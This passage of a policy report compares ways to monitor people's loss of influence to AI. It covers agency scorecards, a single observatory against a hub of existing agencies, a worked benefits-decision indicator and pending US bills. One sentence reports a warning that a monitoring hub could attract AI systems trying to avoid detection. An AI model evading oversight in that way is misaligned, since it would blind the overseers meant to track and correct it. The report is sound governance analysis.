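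| Statistical offices | 1: They ask firms whether they use AI, but not who decides. | 1: Career staff publish their methods, but a president can dismiss their head. | 2: Some surveys are compulsory. | 0: Nobody has to answer a statistic. |
| UK AI Security Institute | 1: One team monitors overreliance, but ministers can end its work. | 0: It belongs to a government department. | 0: Companies choose whether to cooperate. | 0: Ministers can ignore its advice. |
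| EU AI Office and its panel | 1: A loss of influence counts only if it stems from frontier capabilities. | 1: The panel is independent of AI firms, but the Commission appoints it. | 2: The Office can fine model providers that refuse access. | 0: The Commission can leave an alert unanswered. |
| OECD | 1: It counts incidents, which a gradual loss rarely causes. | 1: Governments approve its reports, but not each incident entry. | 0: Companies report voluntarily. | 0: No member has to reply. |
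| UN scientific panel | 1: It reviews research on human autonomy, but cannot collect data. | 1: Governments do not approve its findings, but it needs donations. | 0: It relies on existing research. | 0: Governments discuss its report without having to answer it. |
| IMF | 0: It examines economies, not who makes decisions. | 1: Its economists can be candid, but governments own it. | 1: Members must supply data, but not on individual firms. | 1: Its reports normally include the government's views. |
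| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | 0: Its task is to protect the financial system. | 2: The governor has one fixed term, and a levy funds the work. | 2: Banks must give information to their supervisors. | 2: Two regulators must comply or explain. |
| National audit offices | 1: They can examine the state's AI, but rarely a private firm's. | 2: Ministers generally cannot dismiss their heads. | 2: They have a legal right to government files. | 2: US agencies must answer within 180 days. |
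| Fiscal councils | 0: They examine public finances. | 1: The law protects them until a hostile majority rewrites it. | 2: Britain's can demand records and explanations from departments. | 2: EU governments must follow their assessments or explain within two months. |
| UK Climate Change Committee | 0: It covers emissions and adaptation. | 1: Its experts are independent, but ministers appoint them. | 0: It relies on an official inventory. | 2: Ministers must answer its reports, though they can move the deadline. |
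| Universities and non-profits | 0: Nobody has formally assigned them the task. | 1: Ministers do not control them, but funders can leave. | 1: EU law gives researchers access to some platform data. | 0: Anyone can ignore them. |

Adding up the rows would be misleading. The Financial Policy Committee would get six points out of eight, but it has no reason to ask who decides on a loan unless that could endanger a bank.

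No body gets full marks for mandate. Six get partial marks, but audit offices are the only ones among them that anyone has to respond to, and they mostly cover only the state. The other three bodies to which others have a full duty to respond work on finance, budgets or climate.

The gaps in the agencies' monitoring overlap most clearly in private business. Suppose a recruitment agency's software rejects applicants without anyone checking its decisions. A statistical office could count such agencies but not name them, and the EU AI Office could generally question only the company that built the underlying model. No minister would have to explain the total number of such agencies.

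### What a single observatory could add

HIIG compares AI observatories to the public health observatories that track disease. It calls them the "eyes" of democratic governance, which find problems for regulators to fix. These observatories have no legal powers, but HIIG wants lawmakers to require AI developers and users to give them data. It also wants lawmakers to connect the observatories' findings to policy through compulsory consultations and legislative review. An observatory with mandatory access to data and this formal role in policymaking would be a new public authority.

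A dedicated observatory would find it harder to drop the work, because monitoring human influence would be its only job. An agency with other duties, such as the Census Bureau, can remove a question and still have plenty to do.

The other main advantage is that one body could connect records that different companies hold. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information into three kinds. Companies that host models know how much each industry uses them. Companies that build applications know what people use them for. Information about effects comes from incident reports, surveys of the people affected and economic statistics.

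None of these sources would show a loss of influence by itself. If a host reports that lenders' use of its model has tripled, the lenders might only be using it to draft letters. An application company's records could show that most of the requests concern whether to approve a loan, and a survey of rejected borrowers could show that few managed to reach a person who could reconsider. Together, the three sources would suggest that people had lost influence over lending and identify which software to examine first.

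Stein and colleagues cite drug safety as a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. They also note that accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Both precedents concern outcomes that people recognise as harmful, so they support linking the data more than any particular way of measuring influence.

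A single observatory would also give the public someone to hold responsible. If a country discovered in 2035 that no one in its benefits offices could still judge a claim, six agencies sharing the monitoring could each say that another was responsible, but the director of a single observatory could not.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a single expert body to study how new technology might affect the country, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 studies, including one in 1987 on how employers used computers to monitor office workers. It usually set out options for Congress without recommending one.

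In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 200 staff and cost around $22 million a year. The Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and critics argued that the office was slow and that other agencies could do its work. Some Republicans also resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The office closed that September. The law that created it remains in force, but Congress has not funded the office since.

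The even split between the parties did not protect the office, because Congress could close it with one ordinary budget vote. Since no one had to respond to its reports, members of Congress could lose it without immediately noticing. The claim that other agencies could take over its work was too optimistic. GAO, the federal audit office, began a small trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a large dedicated team only in 2019. A country that closed its only monitor of human influence might similarly go a generation without comparable figures.

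### Why existing agencies might do better

Legal powers to demand data are hard to obtain, and several agencies already have them. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. A new observatory would need years of legislation before it could demand as much as statisticians, auditors and bank supervisors can.

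Existing agencies also know what counts as a real decision in their own field. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) refers to officers in armed conflict who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. Twenty seconds is too little time to decide to kill someone, but it might be enough for an experienced nurse to see that software has ranked a patient wrongly. A health regulator could judge this more easily than a general observatory that applied one time limit to everything.

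Spreading the work across agencies can also protect it, but only if their work overlaps, so that a government would have to silence several agencies instead of one. Suppose four agencies each handle one step in producing a figure, and each has a 90% chance of doing its part in a given year. The chance that all four succeed and the figure appears is 66%. If two agencies each produce the whole figure separately, with the same 90% chance, the chance that at least one publishes it is 99%. Both calculations assume that the agencies fail independently, which they wouldn't if one finance minister cut all their budgets.

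Argentina's provinces could expose the false inflation figures only because their work overlapped with the national institute's in this way.

### A hub in Frankfurt

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created in 2010 after the financial crisis, lies between the two designs. It brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors to look for systemic risks in finance. The European Central Bank's president chairs it, and the bank provides its small staff. The board gets most of its data from existing authorities.

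The board can send a government or supervisor a warning, or a recommendation that the recipient must either follow or give reasons for not following, but it cannot issue binding orders. It then assesses whether the recipient has complied. Publishing a warning or recommendation requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

In November 2016 the board warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets, such as high household debt. In September 2019 it decided that six of the eight had still not done enough and made formal recommendations to them. As the hub, the board noticed a danger that national authorities had tolerated. But almost three years passed between the warnings and the recommendations, even though the authorities already had tools for limiting mortgages.

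Its membership is also a weakness, because national central bank governors hold most of the votes and so judge problems in which their own institutions may be involved. A hub made up of ministries to monitor human influence would be even more lenient, because each ministry would know that its own software might be examined next.

Bollinger and colleagues propose a more independent hub to monitor a related danger, AI systems that operate outside human control. Safety institutes, universities, campaign groups and individual analysts would contribute evidence, mostly from public sources. The researchers drew on 14 expert interviews and estimate that the hub would cost around $50 million over its first two or three years. Foundations would provide most of the money, and the share from any one funder or region would be capped.

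Part of that proposal applies directly to gradual disempowerment. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check AI agents less as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. A monitor would therefore have to watch how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. Procurement records and budgets, which are often public, can show that an institution is changing in this way. But the proposed hub could not compel access, so it would miss records of individual decisions.

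A small hub that relied on existing agencies' legal powers would probably work better than a large observatory or a loose network. It would set common definitions, combine the results and make recommendations to ministers and regulators, who would have to follow them or explain why not. Independent members should hold most of the votes, and at least two agencies should be able to produce each important figure. The European board's experience suggests that such a hub can work, but doesn't show how well it would work where people disagree about what to measure.

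### One indicator under both designs

A good test of the two designs is how well each could measure the share of benefit decisions that no person reviewed or could change. A monitor would first have to define which decisions count. It could reasonably include a decision if nobody opened the applicant's file before the decision took effect, or if somebody opened it but could not change the result.

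The benefits agency described earlier decides 40,000 claims a month. Suppose nobody opens the file in 26,000 of them. Caseworkers open the other 14,000, but in 2,000 of those the software only lets them add a comment. The indicator is then 28,000 out of 40,000, or 70%. If the agency counted only unopened files, it would report 65%. If it argued that a person can change any decision on appeal, it could report 0%.

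| Step | One observatory | Existing agencies with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Define | The observatory sets the rule. | The hub sets one rule for all benefit offices. |
| Collect | It takes the agency's logs each month. | The statistical office takes them under its own powers. |
| Check | Its inspectors examine a sample of case files. | The audit office examines the sample. |
| Publish | It publishes the figure on a fixed date. | The statistical office publishes the figure, and the hub sets it beside those for hiring and lending. |
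| Answer | The benefits minister answers the observatory in parliament. | The benefits minister answers the hub in parliament. |

The inspectors' check matters because the agency keeps the logs. If inspectors examined 400 randomly chosen decisions and found that 70% met the definition, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain why the agency had reported 60%. The inspectors would have to compare the logs with the letters sent to claimants and ask caseworkers to show what the software lets them change.

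Approvals and refusals also need separate figures, because few people mind if a computer grants them a benefit at once, but a refusal can leave a family unable to pay rent. If the agency refuses 8,000 claims a month and 3,200 of those refusals meet the definition, the share for refusals is 40%, which is lower than the headline figure.

A single observatory would be faster, since its inspectors could talk to the people who handle the logs. But a minister who replaced its director could weaken the definition, the check and the publication date together. If existing agencies shared the work, the minister would have to pressure the statistical office and the audit office as well as the hub. However, the audit office might skip the check in a year when it considered hospital spending more urgent, so the law would have to require and fund the check every year.

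Under both designs the same minister has to answer, so the duty to respond drafted earlier from Britain's climate law would work with either.

### What the claimant gets

Neither design helps a claimant whose benefit the software has wrongly refused. She may not even know that the decision on her claim was among the 70% reported to Parliament.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, make this criticism with evidence from North Carolina. They read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina's government on AI. They conclude that the state practises "visibility-first governance", in which officials must keep track of the AI they use but the people affected gain no new rights.

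The clearest example is notice, which North Carolina's rules direct state agencies to give anyone their use of AI may affect. But the rules expressly create no enforceable right, so a claimant who receives no notice cannot use them to demand it. The state also committed in its July 2026 plan not to let AI make final decisions on benefits, but the plan is only advisory.

Claimants still have an important protection in the right to appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to question its role in the decision.

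Federal policy has moved in a similar direction. A 2024 memorandum required US agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out of AI. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories of AI systems, human oversight and appeals. Officials apparently find inventories easier to keep than rights people can use against them.

Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of "legitimacy before protection", the danger that published inventories and plans make people trust a government's AI before anyone can challenge it. They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it occurs, and they interviewed no one affected by the decisions. But a monitor could easily have this effect. A minister might cite the observatory's existence as proof that benefit claims were being handled safely, even while the observatory's own figures got worse.

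Four questions from their framework would help a lawmaker avoid this: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who can correct the harm. A monitor alone addresses only the first two. The benefits agency could address the others by stating in every refusal letter whether a person had reviewed the case, and by giving the claimant a right to have someone reconsider it.

The monitor should probably not handle complaints itself. With 28,000 such decisions a month at one agency, even a 1% complaint rate would bring 280 cases a month, and urgent cases would soon displace the long-term work. Stein and colleagues suggest an ombudsman, an official who would investigate the public's reports of harm from AI. The monitor could use the ombudsman's totals as evidence. If claimants asked for 500 reviews and caseworkers changed 150 decisions, that would show that people could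 still influence the outcome and that the software made many mistakes in the contested cases.

### The power of the monitor

A central monitor could itself take influence away from people. Its definition of a human decision would affect how every hospital, bank and ministry organised its work. If it counted a case as reviewed after thirty seconds, managers would soon tell staff to keep each file open just long enough to qualify. HIIG acknowledges that observatories lack a direct democratic mandate, so critics can call them elitist.

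The monitor would also hold dangerous information, such as which services could not run without a particular model and how few people could take over if that model failed. Bollinger and colleagues warn that their proposed hub would attract spies and perhaps AI systems trying to avoid detection. Spreading the records among several agencies would limit what one theft could reveal but give thieves more places to try.

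Logs of how long each caseworker spent on a claim would also let an agency identify those who checked the software carefully and punish them for being slow. The monitor could avoid this by collecting totals for each office and giving inspectors temporary access to individual files. The law could also bar employers from using these records in staff appraisals.

The monitor would also use AI, since it could hardly read millions of log entries without software. Bollinger and colleagues argue that AI should help human analysts without replacing their judgement. The monitor should publish the same indicator about itself, because it would become an AI-run system if an AI model classified every decision and nobody could overrule it.

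A monitor that can publish findings but not impose penalties is much less threatening than a regulator. Still, it is safer for separate bodies to set the definitions and collect the data, which is another argument for a small hub. The audit office could check the hub's work, and a parliamentary committee could require the hub to explain any change of definition.

### The bills before Congress

US lawmakers have concentrated on creating a regulator. Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

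| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would work | What it would monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Risks from advanced models |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Risks from advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Risks from advanced models, the pace of development and human oversight of it |

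Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. That version required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by emergency powers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and her version has no formal Republican partner.

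The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing human influence. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make developers "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce this, the center would have to define meaningful oversight and decide how to measure it, which no American agency has done. The rule would cover only AI companies' development of frontier models, so a benefits office could still let software decide every claim. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

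A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the same center track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would measure AI's capabilities in only one field, so it would help monitor human influence at AI companies but not at a bank or a ministry.

None of these proposals, as described, would track people's influence over the economy, the state or culture. A modest amendment could begin to do so by requiring companies that host models to report usage by industry, as Stein and colleagues suggest, and requiring federal agencies to report how many benefits decisions nobody reviewed. The Census Bureau could publish the usage figures, and GAO could check the agencies' counts.

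The sponsors will soon have a chance to add something like this. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.
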